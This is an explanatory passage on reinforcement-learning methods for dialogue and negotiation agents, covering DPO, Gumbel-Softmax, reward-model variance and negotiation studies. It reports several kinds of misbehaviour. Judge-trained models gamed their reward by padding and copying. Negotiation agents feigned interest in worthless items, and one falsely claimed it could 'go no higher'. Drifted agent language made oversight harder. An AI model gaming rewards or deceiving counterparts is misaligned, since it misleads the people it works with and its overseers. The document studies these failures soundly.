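Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no rewards it leaves the expected direction of a prompt's gradient unchanged, so only the size changes. If the model succeeds half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, the slopes in the two-reply example would be 0.25 and 0.0099, a ratio of 25 to 1. After division, with large groups, they are about 0.5 and 0.1, a ratio of 5 to 1. Division therefore gives more influence to prompts on which the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

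If every reply in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no gradient. If B has a probability of 0.001 and each group has 16 replies, about 98% of groups will contain only A. For groups with several correct answers, *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) proposes a bonus for those whose gradient at the model's output layer points in a similar direction to that of an expert's worked solution. This gives correct answers different rewards, but it can't help a group that has none, and a friendly chat has no expert solution to compare with.

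### Early training on BLEU

Ranzato and colleagues were among the first to train a text generator this way. They tested it on headline writing, translation from German and image captioning, with BLEU or ROUGE as the reward. Starting REINFORCE from a random model failed completely, a more extreme form of the 0.001 problem. Their method, MIXER, began with likelihood training. It then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each text and extended it backwards in stages to the whole text.

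| Task and score | Likelihood | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions, BLEU | 27.80 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, DAD achieved most of the gain without using BLEU in training, so the improvement may have come largely from training the model on its own words. In headline generation, DAD made results worse, and only training on the score helped.

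The gains were also specific to the score used in training. A headline-generation model trained on ROUGE got a BLEU score of 5.80, below the 8.16 of the model trained on likelihood alone, while one trained on BLEU got 9.32. The paper includes no human ratings of the results.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) added that check. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so the reward was a similar score called GLEU. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four tokens that the machine's text shares with the reference, divides that count by the total number of such sequences in each text, and takes the lower result. The training program sampled 15 translations of each sentence and used their mean reward as the baseline. It also kept a small amount of likelihood training in the objective.

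Reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU score of eight English-to-French models from 38.95 to 39.92. Combining the eight models raised the score to 40.35 without reinforcement learning and 41.16 with it. People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. The models' translations averaged 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it, while human translations averaged 4.82.

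Google offered three possible reasons for the lack of visible improvement: too few sentences, a BLEU gain too small for people to notice, or a mismatch between BLEU and quality. The experiment can't distinguish between them, and a difference of 0.02 is no evidence that the translations got worse. But the extra training had taken about three days on 96 processors without a visible improvement, so Google left the step out of its tests on production data.

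The reward was probably the weak point, since policy gradients have worked well with other rewards. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) used learned reward models for translation and found that the version trained with reinforcement learning did slightly better. The comparison relied mainly on BLEURT, a learned metric not used in training. That is better than scoring a model with its own reward, but it is not a human rating.

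### Sending the gradient through blended words

The reward in REINFORCE indicates how well a reply did, but not which word to change. If a neural network computes the score, its gradient provides that information by showing how the score would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. The gradient can't pass through the step where the model picks a single token, and one workaround is to pass on a blend of tokens instead.

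Jang and colleagues' Gumbel-Softmax produces such blends while keeping the randomness of sampling. For option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the program draws a random number $g_i$ from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to $\log \pi_i$. Picking the option with the largest total is exactly equivalent to sampling with the original probabilities. Replacing "pick the largest" with a softmax makes the result smooth:

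$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how definite the choice is. Suppose the agent gives "eight" a probability of 0.6 and "seven" 0.4, and the random draws are 0.1 and 0.8. The totals are −0.41 and −0.12, so "seven" has the higher total. At a temperature of 1 the blend is 57% "seven" and 43% "eight", and at 0.1 it is 95% and 5%. Because the randomness is in $g$ and not in the parameters, the program can compute how raising the probability of "seven" would change the blend, and then the score.

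At a low temperature, each blend is close to a real word, but the gradients vary widely from one draw to the next. Raising the temperature makes the gradients steadier but produces blends unlike real text. The straight-through version passes the single word "seven" to the scoring network, then computes the gradient as if the input had been the blend. The network therefore scores real text, but the gradient is only approximate.

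In Jang and colleagues' tests, a network filled in the bottom half of a handwritten digit using 20 internal ten-way choices. Its error was 59.0 with Gumbel-Softmax, 59.7 with the straight-through version and 73.1 with REINFORCE. A reply has far more possible values than 20 ten-way choices, so the result doesn't carry over directly to dialogue. Ranzato and colleagues had already tried a simpler kind of blending for text, in which they fed the model a weighted mixture of its most likely next words. This barely improved translation and slightly lowered scores on the other two tasks.

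Researchers have since used Gumbel noise inside large language models. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains a model that reasons in blended tokens instead of definite words, and uses the noise to vary the model's attempts. It doesn't need a gradient from the reward, but two methods from 2026 use that gradient to steer text.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in a few at a time. A program can therefore adjust the predictions for all the remaining blanks before filling any of them in. The reward model takes each word as an embedding and was trained only on embeddings of real words, so its score for a blend of embeddings is unreliable, especially when the blend mixes many words. The straight-through version scores a real word, so the score is sound, but the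 more uncertain the language model's prediction is, the further the blend lies from the word that was scored.

Their method, EntRGi, mixes the two inputs differently at each position:

$$e = (1 - w)\,e_{\text{blend}} + w\,e_{\text{word}}, \qquad w = \frac{H}{\log K}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly the language model spreads probability over the words in its vocabulary. It ranges from 0, when one word is certain, to $\log K$, when all $K$ words are equally likely. The reward model therefore receives mostly the blend when entropy is low, because the blend is then close to a real word, and mostly a sampled word when entropy is high.

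In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the best of four replies had an average reward of 2.99 without guidance, 3.95 with blends, 3.62 with the straight-through version and 3.91 with EntRGi. A separate judge model gave them 4.15, 4.22, 4.22 and 4.25, in the same order. All three kinds of guidance raised both scores, but their judge scores differed by at most 0.03.

Tejaswi and colleagues also used likelihood training to train models on the guided replies. After the same number of steps, these models earned up to 0.90 more reward than ones trained with a version of GRPO. Computing the reward model's gradients takes time, and the new method took less wall-clock time in only one of four settings. The same reward was used to guide the training and to compare the models, so a higher value doesn't establish that the replies were better. In the steering tests, an outside judge's scores fell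 sharply when the program took more than four gradient steps at each stage.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) steers ordinary language models, which write from left to right. When the model's prediction of the next word is very uncertain, the method uses the reward model's gradient to choose a single word and inserts it, and the model continues from there. The method tries several continuations and keeps the one with the highest reward. It makes such small changes because the gradients are noisy. An earlier method, SEA, used the gradients to change the model's predictions directly, and the text often became incoherent. SEA's replies scored 7.34 for helpfulness with a judge model, compared with 8.03 for the same language model without SEA.

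Gradients from a reward model can carry more information about each reply than a single number, but a developer can compute them only when the score comes from a differentiable network whose internals they can access.

### Learning from choices

Most human judgements for training arrive as choices between two replies. A choice has no gradient, so developers fit a smooth function to many of them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual method, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. It assumes that each reply has a hidden quality $r$, and that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

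$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. A reward model is a neural network, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Its loss on a pair with preferred reply $y_w$ and rejected reply $y_l$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

If the network gives the preferred reply a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, it predicts the human choice with probability 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Reversing the two scores would make the loss 1.31. The loss changes smoothly with both scores, so training can raise the preferred reply's score and lower the other's, even though the annotator only picked one of the two replies.

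Only the difference between two replies' scores matters, so adding 10 points to every reply to the same message changes neither the predicted choices nor which replies the best policy would favour. Reward-model scores for replies to different messages therefore need not be comparable, and a reply that scores 3 for one message may be worse than a reply that scores 1 for another. The model also assumes a single quality scale for everybody. If half the annotators always want a warning about seeing a doctor and half never do, the best-fitting score difference between replies with and without the warning is zero, the same as if nobody cared.

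Once the reward model is trained, the policy must still be trained. Strictly speaking, the average reward is differentiable, as the two-reply example showed, but backpropagation can't pass through the sampled tokens. Rafailov and colleagues call the usual objective itself non-differentiable because text consists of separate tokens. The common solution has been PPO, which requires sampling replies throughout training and keeping several large networks in memory.

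Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids the sampling with some algebra. Suppose the aim is the highest average reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible policy is then known exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It takes the reference model's probabilities, raises those of high-reward replies and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible reply. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

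$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same $x$, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. The last step is to put the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one. Let $\rho_w$ be the preferred reply's probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let $\rho_l$ be the same ratio for the rejected reply. The DPO loss is then

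$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}\right)$$

Both ratios use only probabilities of fixed text, as in likelihood training. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the preferred reply's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss to 0.626. The gradient is weighted more heavily for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

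The loss can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the reply that people preferred. If the preferred reply becomes half as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss drops to 0.616, which is lower than in the previous example. The lost probability goes to replies that nobody has rated. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a related limit of DPO, which pushes one reply in a pair up and the other down even when both are better, or both worse, than what the model now writes.

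DPO suits a developer who has a good set of recent comparisons and little computing power. It can also use any score that ranks two replies, since a program can use the score to label the pairs in place of a person. A reward model is the better choice when the policy will change a lot, because it can score replies that did not exist when the annotators made their choices, although those scores may be wrong.

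### Accurate rewards that give slow training

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure the gap between the scores, but the policy gradient depends on that gap. In the earlier example, replies A and B had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 0 and 1. If the rewards are 0.50 and 0.51 instead, the ranking is the same and the accuracy is still 100%, but the slope on B's logit falls to 0.24 × 0.01 = 0.0024, a hundredth of what it was.

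Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. When the reward variance is low, meaning that the replies the policy is likely to write get similar rewards, the objective is nearly flat around the current policy. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies this minimum by ten.

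The test used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so the scores from a strong existing reward model were treated as the true ones. Five reward models were trained on its outputs, and a sixth gave the true scores compressed without changing their order. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

The five trained models ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly, and their reward variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

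Accuracy still matters. After one pass of training, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, though these figures are rough because there were so few reward models. In longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect models and could start to fall. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance, which was publicly available, produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

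The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that only distinguishes rude replies from polite ones gives a strong gradient to an agent that is sometimes rude and almost none to one that is always polite. A ranking of reward models made without reference to the policy can't reflect this difference. A developer can estimate the variance with little compute by sampling several replies from the current policy and measuring the spread of their scores.

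GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the hundredfold loss in the simple example. For three copies of A at 0.50 and two of B at 0.51, the mean is 0.504 and the standard deviation is 0.0049, so the advantages are −0.82 and 1.22, exactly as they were for rewards of 0 and 1. This helps a great deal if the difference of 0.01 was a real preference, but if it was an accident of the reward model's training, GRPO now trains on it as strongly as on the difference between a right booking and a wrong one.

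Dividing by the group's standard deviation still leaves a difference small if other differences in the group are much larger. In a group with rewards of 0, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the advantages are about −1.73, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.61. The model learns to avoid the worst reply but gets almost no training signal to prefer the best reply over the two middling ones.

### Human likelihood against a judge's score

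Training for likelihood and training for reward can lead to very different conversations, even with the same starting model and data. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared the two in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, on the task of writing what a person would say next. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 76,052 examples from DailyDialog, a collection of short, everyday conversations written by people.

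Two versions of the model were trained using GRPO with a judge model's score as the reward, and two were trained to raise the log-probability of the reply the person had actually written. In each pair, one version wrote its reasoning before replying and the other replied directly.

The judge compared each of 16 sampled replies with the real one. It gave up to one point for matching the real reply's meaning and intent, and up to one for including all its information. Gandhi and colleagues had also considered scoring intention and style, but even their strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human ratings at only about 0.35 on those, compared with above 0.5 on meaning and information.

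Claude Opus 4.5 was too expensive to use in training, so the judge was another copy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its ratings had correlations above 0.5 with Claude's on the two chosen scores. This is limited evidence that its ratings would agree with people's. If one judge has a correlation of 0.5 with people and a second has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, the second judge's correlation with people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

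Raising the log-probability is ordinary likelihood training if the model replies directly. With reasoning it is harder, because the reasoning consists of sampled tokens and the data contain no human reasoning to imitate. Write $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the human reply. The probability of the reply is an average over all the reasoning the model might write, and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

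$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Gandhi and colleagues raise the right-hand side. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) + \big(\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - b\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\Big]$$

The left part is likelihood training on the human reply, given the reasoning. The right part is REINFORCE with a baseline, which makes reasoning more probable if it helped to predict that reply. There are two parts because the reward is one of the model's own probabilities and so depends on the parameters, whereas the plain policy gradient assumes that the reward does not depend on them.

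Two annotators then each compared every version's replies with the real ones for 100 conversations, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply. A version indistinguishable from people would win about half the time.

| Training | Judge's reward at the end, out of 2 | Mean log-probability of the human reply | Win rate against the human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
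| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Likelihood, direct reply | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge, direct reply | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's reward rose steadily in both versions trained on it, while the human replies became less probable. If the log-probabilities are averages per token, the perplexity was 35 for the untrained model, about 27,000 for the judge-trained version with reasoning, and 3.5 for the likelihood-trained version with reasoning. Perplexity favours the versions trained on likelihood, so the annotators' choices are a fairer test. The judge-trained versions won no comparisons, although the model they started from had won more than a third.

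The judge-trained models had learned several tricks:

- writing extremely long replies
- repeating details of the conversation back to the speaker
- asking unnecessary clarifying questions
- putting several alternative replies in parentheses
- copying recent messages word for word

The information score helps to explain some of these tricks. It rewarded a reply for containing everything in the human's reply and didn't penalise additions, so a model that couldn't predict what the person had said could include several guesses. GLEU, despite its faults, would have penalised this because it also counts how much of the machine's text is in the reference. The meaning score should have penalised the padding too, but the small judge evidently missed much of it. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a length-based reward, but the model learned others.

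Reasoning helped the judge-trained model earn more reward but made it sound less like a person. It seemed to help the model trained with the likelihood objective. In one conversation about a sick child, the version with reasoning replied as a parent would, offering to call the doctor and stay at home, while the version without it suggested that the child should go to the doctor. But the win rates with and without reasoning differ by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with 100 conversations.

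The goal in the experiment was to produce replies that a person would give, which favors likelihood training because the data contain exactly such replies. A booking agent or a negotiator needs to do better than the people in its transcripts, and imitation alone doesn't train it to do that. The judge was also small and easy to fool. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the study didn't train any model against it, so nobody knows which new tricks would have appeared.

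## Scoring and training a negotiator

A negotiation ends in terms that a program can read, such as a price or a division of goods. Developers can therefore use a verifiable reward, which is computed from the outcome rather than from the opinion of a person or a judge model. An agent can't raise this reward by padding its replies, which is how models raised their scores when Gandhi and colleagues trained them with a small judge model. But the developer still has to decide which number to compute, and the result of training also depends on whom the agent practises against.

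### Scoring a deal

Suppose A and B have to divide one book, two hats and three balls. A values the book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. B values the book at 4 points, each hat at 0 and each ball at 2. The six items total 10 points for each of them, and neither knows the other's values. The table shows four of the 24 possible splits.

| A receives | A's points | B's points | Joint welfare | Pareto optimal |
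|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and both hats | 7 | 6 | 13 | No |
| Both hats and one ball | 7 | 8 | 15 | Yes |
| Both hats | 6 | 10 | 16 | Yes |
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |

The simplest score is an agent's own points. Both splits give A 7 points, so an agent trained only on A's points has no reason to prefer the second. Joint welfare, the sum of both sides' points, is 2 points higher for the second split. A split is Pareto optimal if no other split would give one side more without giving the other less. The first split is not Pareto optimal, because swapping A's book for one of B's balls would give B 2 more points and leave A's score unchanged.

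A Pareto-optimal split can be very unfair. Giving everything to A is Pareto optimal because any change would lower A's score. Joint welfare is highest when A gets only the hats, but A then scores one point less than in the second split. Adding the points also assumes that a point matters as much to A as to B, and setting both totals at 10 doesn't make that true.

When two people negotiate only over price, any money the buyer saves comes from the seller, so joint welfare is the same at any agreed price. A more useful score is the surplus share, the fraction of the gap between the two sides' limits that an agent captures. Researchers often average it over completed deals only, so it needs to be read alongside the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement.

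### Training on points in 2017

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to play this kind of game in English. They first paid crowdworkers to negotiate by text chat over how to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), which produced 5,808 dialogues. If they failed to agree, both scored 0. The workers agreed in 80.1% of the dialogues and averaged 6.0 points. About a quarter of their deals were not Pareto optimal, so people also often miss chances to raise one side's score without lowering the other's.

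A supervised agent learned through likelihood training to continue these dialogues. It wrote fluent English but compromised too easily. There are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a counter-offer, so an acceptance was often more probable than any single counter-offer, even when holding out would have earned a higher score.

Lewis and colleagues then trained the agent further with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, using the agent's own points as the reward. The agent practised in 4,086 simulated conversations with a copy of the supervised agent whose parameters stayed fixed. After every four reinforcement-learning updates, they made one supervised update on the human dialogues.

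They also tried a planning method called rollouts, which needs no further training. The agent drafts ten possible messages, simulates five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sends the message that earns the most points on average. The table compares all four agents. In the tests with people, the researchers told participants that their partners were human.

| Agent | Points against the supervised agent | Points against people | Deal rate with people | Agent's points per deal with people |
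|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| RL and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The RL agent easily beat the simulated partner it had practised with, but it lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. The supervised agent had averaged 4.7 against people, 0.4 more than the agent trained on points. The paper gives no margins of error, and this difference may be chance, but the results against people show no sign of the 1.7-point gain the RL agent made against the simulated partner.

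The RL agent scored slightly higher than the supervised agent when it reached a deal (6.4 versus 6.2), but it reached deals less often (67.3% of negotiations versus 76.5%). Counting failed negotiations as zero, its average score was therefore lower, at 4.3 versus 4.7.

Lewis and colleagues write in their introduction that the RL agents outperformed the supervised ones in negotiations with people. The RL agents did score higher on completed deals, and the gap between agent and partner narrowed from 1.1 points to 0.7. But their average score over all negotiations was not higher, even though training gave failed negotiations a reward of 0. The slides for a talk on the work, *Deal of No Deal?* by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, show the same scores against people. In the abstract of the conference version, published in September 2017, Lewis and colleagues credit only rollouts with a dramatic improvement.

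The simulated partner poorly predicted how people would respond. Repeating a demand worked better on it than on people, so training made repetition more common. In one conversation on the slides, the agent wrote "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person asked whether the agent was reading the messages and then walked away. People often preferred 0 points to giving in to an opponent who wouldn't compromise.

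The agent that combined RL with rollouts also annoyed people by opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end and were rarely followed by more bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suspect that this led the agent's simulations to predict that such offers would be accepted.

The combined agent's results show that a single score can be misleading. It outscored people by 4.6 to 4.2, and 82.4% of its deals with them were Pareto optimal, the highest share of the four agents. But both sides did worse than when people negotiated with the supervised agent, which averaged 4.7 while people averaged 5.8. More than 40% of the combined agent's negotiations failed. A failure gives both sides 0, so it doesn't widen the gap between them, and the Pareto figure counts only completed deals.

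### Feigned interest

Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which an agent pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to it, then gave up the item as a concession. In one example, the agent's two hats were worth 5 points each, and its four books and one ball were worth nothing. It offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, the agent wrote that it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person accepted, and the agent scored 10 points to the person's 6.

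The paper calls this deception and notes that nobody had designed the agents to do it. It doesn't report how often it happened, or whether the supervised agent and the crowdworkers did it less, so it is hard to tell how much the reward contributed. The agent would not have needed any idea of what the person believed, because a method that selects for points will favour asking for too much at first if that tends to lead to better deals. The final split in the example was Pareto optimal, so none of the scores above would have flagged the conversation.

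### "Balls have zero to me"

Lewis and colleagues froze the practice partner because the conversations had stopped resembling English when they trained both agents at once. In an example from their slides, one agent writes "balls have zero to me", repeats "to me" several more times, and gets replies such as "i can i i everything else". This loss of ordinary human usage in a model trained on outcomes alone is called language drift.

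The reward depends only on how the agents divide the items. When both agents are changing, any string of words, intelligible to a person or not, can work as an offer if the other agent's response leads to a good deal. A frozen partner discourages unintelligible offers because it has learned from human dialogues and is more likely to respond usefully to messages that resemble them. The supervised updates help more directly by raising the probability of human sentences.

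Even with both measures, perplexity on people's messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, although this may partly reflect a change in the content of the agent's messages. Freezing the partner also meant that it couldn't learn to resist a repeated demand, so training didn't discourage the agent from repeating one.

The drift became famous because some news reports wrongly presented it as an emergency. The fact-checking site BOOM traces the story to an article on the website Co.Design about whether researchers should let AI agents develop their own language. The article reported that Facebook had decided to require its bots to use plain English, and quoted a team member who said they wanted bots that could talk to people. By the end of July 2017, newspapers around the world were reporting that Facebook had shut the bots down, and some suggested it had done so out of fear.

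On 1 August 2017, The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* corrected the story that Facebook had shut down an AI. The researchers had changed the training so that the bots would speak more like humans. Their paper, published in June, already described freezing the partner model and adding supervised updates.

The corrections give different causes. The Register blames a software bug, and Co.Design calls it a programming mistake. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, says that the bots had no incentive to stick to English, which fits the paper better. Kahn also describes the odd messages as an efficient shorthand, with "i i can i i i everything else" meaning the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. The paper includes no test of this interpretation. The messages may have carried some meaning,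 but repeatedly saying "to me" isn't efficient.

Dhruv Batra, one of the 2017 researchers, told Kahn that people keep seeing intentions in things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". Even without intentions, agents are still hard to supervise when people can't read their messages. Ryan Lowe, one of the researchers behind ADEM, told The Register that drift was "a very general phenomenon", and it could recur wherever developers train agents together on outcomes alone.

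### Separating strategy from wording

One way to prevent drift is to stop reinforcement learning from changing the words. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) splits the agent into three parts. A parser uses simple rules to reduce each incoming message to a rough label, such as "propose, price 150". A manager, a small neural network, chooses the label for the agent's next move. A generator then finds a sentence that a person wrote for a similar move in a similar context and fills in the new price.

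Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, which chooses from fewer than ten kinds of move and a limited set of prices. The manager can still learn a bad strategy, such as making the same offer every time, but it can't produce "to me to me to me", because people wrote the sentences.

He and colleagues tested the design on the Facebook game and on 6,682 new dialogues in which crowdworkers bargained over items from Craigslist, a site for second-hand goods. Because the design separated strategy from wording, they could train the manager on different rewards without making the language worse. The three rewards were for the agent's own utility, equal outcomes for the two sides, and long conversations. Failing to agree earned −1. In tests with people, the systems succeeded more often and negotiated in a more human-like way than earlier ones that learned strategy and wording together.

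The utility score depends only on price, so it can leave out other parts of a deal. It gives the buyer 1 at the buyer's target price, the seller 1 at the listed price, and both 0 at the midpoint. In one negotiation, a television was listed at $275 and the buyer's target was $192, so the midpoint was $233.50. The two agreed on $225, which gives the buyer 8.5 / 41.5, or about 0.20, and the seller about −0.20. The seller also agreed to deliver the television for free, but the scores would have been the same if the buyer had to collect it.

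Reusing human sentences also limits what the agent can say, and the rough labels lose much of a message's meaning. Large language models write fluently enough that researchers have mostly stopped using separate generators. The two negotiators from 2026 described below still state each offer separately, in a fixed format that a program can read, alongside a message in ordinary prose. But a single model writes the offer and the message, and training on the outcome can change both.

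### A buyer trained on surplus share

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over products from Amazon. The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the seller was an untrained copy of the same model. A program stopped the seller from selling below its cost. The buyer knew its own budget but not the seller's cost. If the two agreed on a price, the reward was

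$$R = \frac{\text{budget} - \text{price}}{|\text{budget} - \text{cost}|}$$

If a buyer with a budget of 50 pays 35 for an item that cost the seller 30, the reward is 15/20, or 0.75. Paying the whole budget earns 0, and paying only the seller's cost earns 1. If the seller's cost is higher than the budget, any deal has a negative reward, so the buyer does better to walk away and earn 0. An offer above the budget, or a message in the wrong format, ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

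The reward is easy to compute in a simulation because the program has both the buyer's budget and the seller's cost. In a real purchase, the buyer's developer would rarely know the seller's cost, so they could usually compute only how much of the budget was left.

Training used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same negotiation, with 512 negotiations in each iteration. Liu and colleagues describe four phases:

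1. In iterations 0 to 12, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. The untrained model had opened close to its budget.
2. In iterations 12 to 20, its offers were so low that sellers often walked away. The deal rate reached its lowest point, and the reward stopped rising because failed negotiations cancelled out a few very cheap purchases.
3. In iterations 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers slightly, and more negotiations ended in a deal.
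4. In iterations 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90% and the conversations grew longer.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. The buyer may instead have learned which sequence of offers this seller tends to accept, with the wording making little difference. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the buyer's offers and replacing its messages with neutral ones, but they support theirs mainly with example conversations.

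In one negotiation, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and raised its offer to the full $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller that it could "go no higher". The seller accepted $30, for a reward of 0.79. The buyer's statement was false, since it could have paid $26 more, but the reward did not penalize false statements.

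The table shows results on 128 products that the buyer had not seen in training, with the same model acting as the seller. Kimi-K2-Thinking has about a trillion parameters and DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion.

| Buyer | Reward | Deal rate | Surplus share on completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.438 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.370 |
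| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 91.8% | 0.327 |
| Untrained Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.239 |

The first four buyers have almost the same deal rate, so that measure alone doesn't show how they differ. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning matters far more than model size for this task. But the comparison favours the trained buyer, because it had practised about 30,000 times against the same model that played the seller, while the larger models had no such practice.

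A fairer test paired the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, a seller it had not faced during training. The trained buyer's reported reward was 0.408, compared with 0.182 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. These figures don't fit the paper's other results. With a 75% deal rate, a surplus share of 0.408 on completed deals and no reward for failed ones, the average reward can't be more than about 0.31. The same calculation gives about 0.17 for GPT-5.4, so the trained buyer still scores much higher.

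The trained buyer also led against sellers instructed to beg, insult it or refuse nearly every offer, although its surplus share against the last group was only 0.133. The gains therefore extend beyond the seller it trained with. But all these sellers were language models, and the 2017 results show that a tactic that works on a model can drive people away.

### A seller trained at four sizes

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms, such as price, delivery and a service plan. The two sides care about different terms to different degrees, so a good trade can benefit both. The sellers were four of Google's Gemma 4 models, with 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters. They practised against two buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and their reward was

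$$r = \begin{cases} \tilde{U} & \text{if there is a deal} \\ -0.3 & \text{if there is none} \end{cases} \;-\; 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{bad}}}{n_{\text{seller}}} \;-\; 0.05\,\frac{\max(0,\ n-9)}{3}$$

Here $\tilde{U}$ is the seller's utility, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. The second term penalizes the share of the seller's turns that a program can't parse, and the third penalizes using more than 9 of the 12 rounds allowed. If a seller gets a utility of 0.6 in 10 rounds and one of its 10 turns can't be parsed, the reward is 0.6 − 0.005 − 0.017, or about 0.578.

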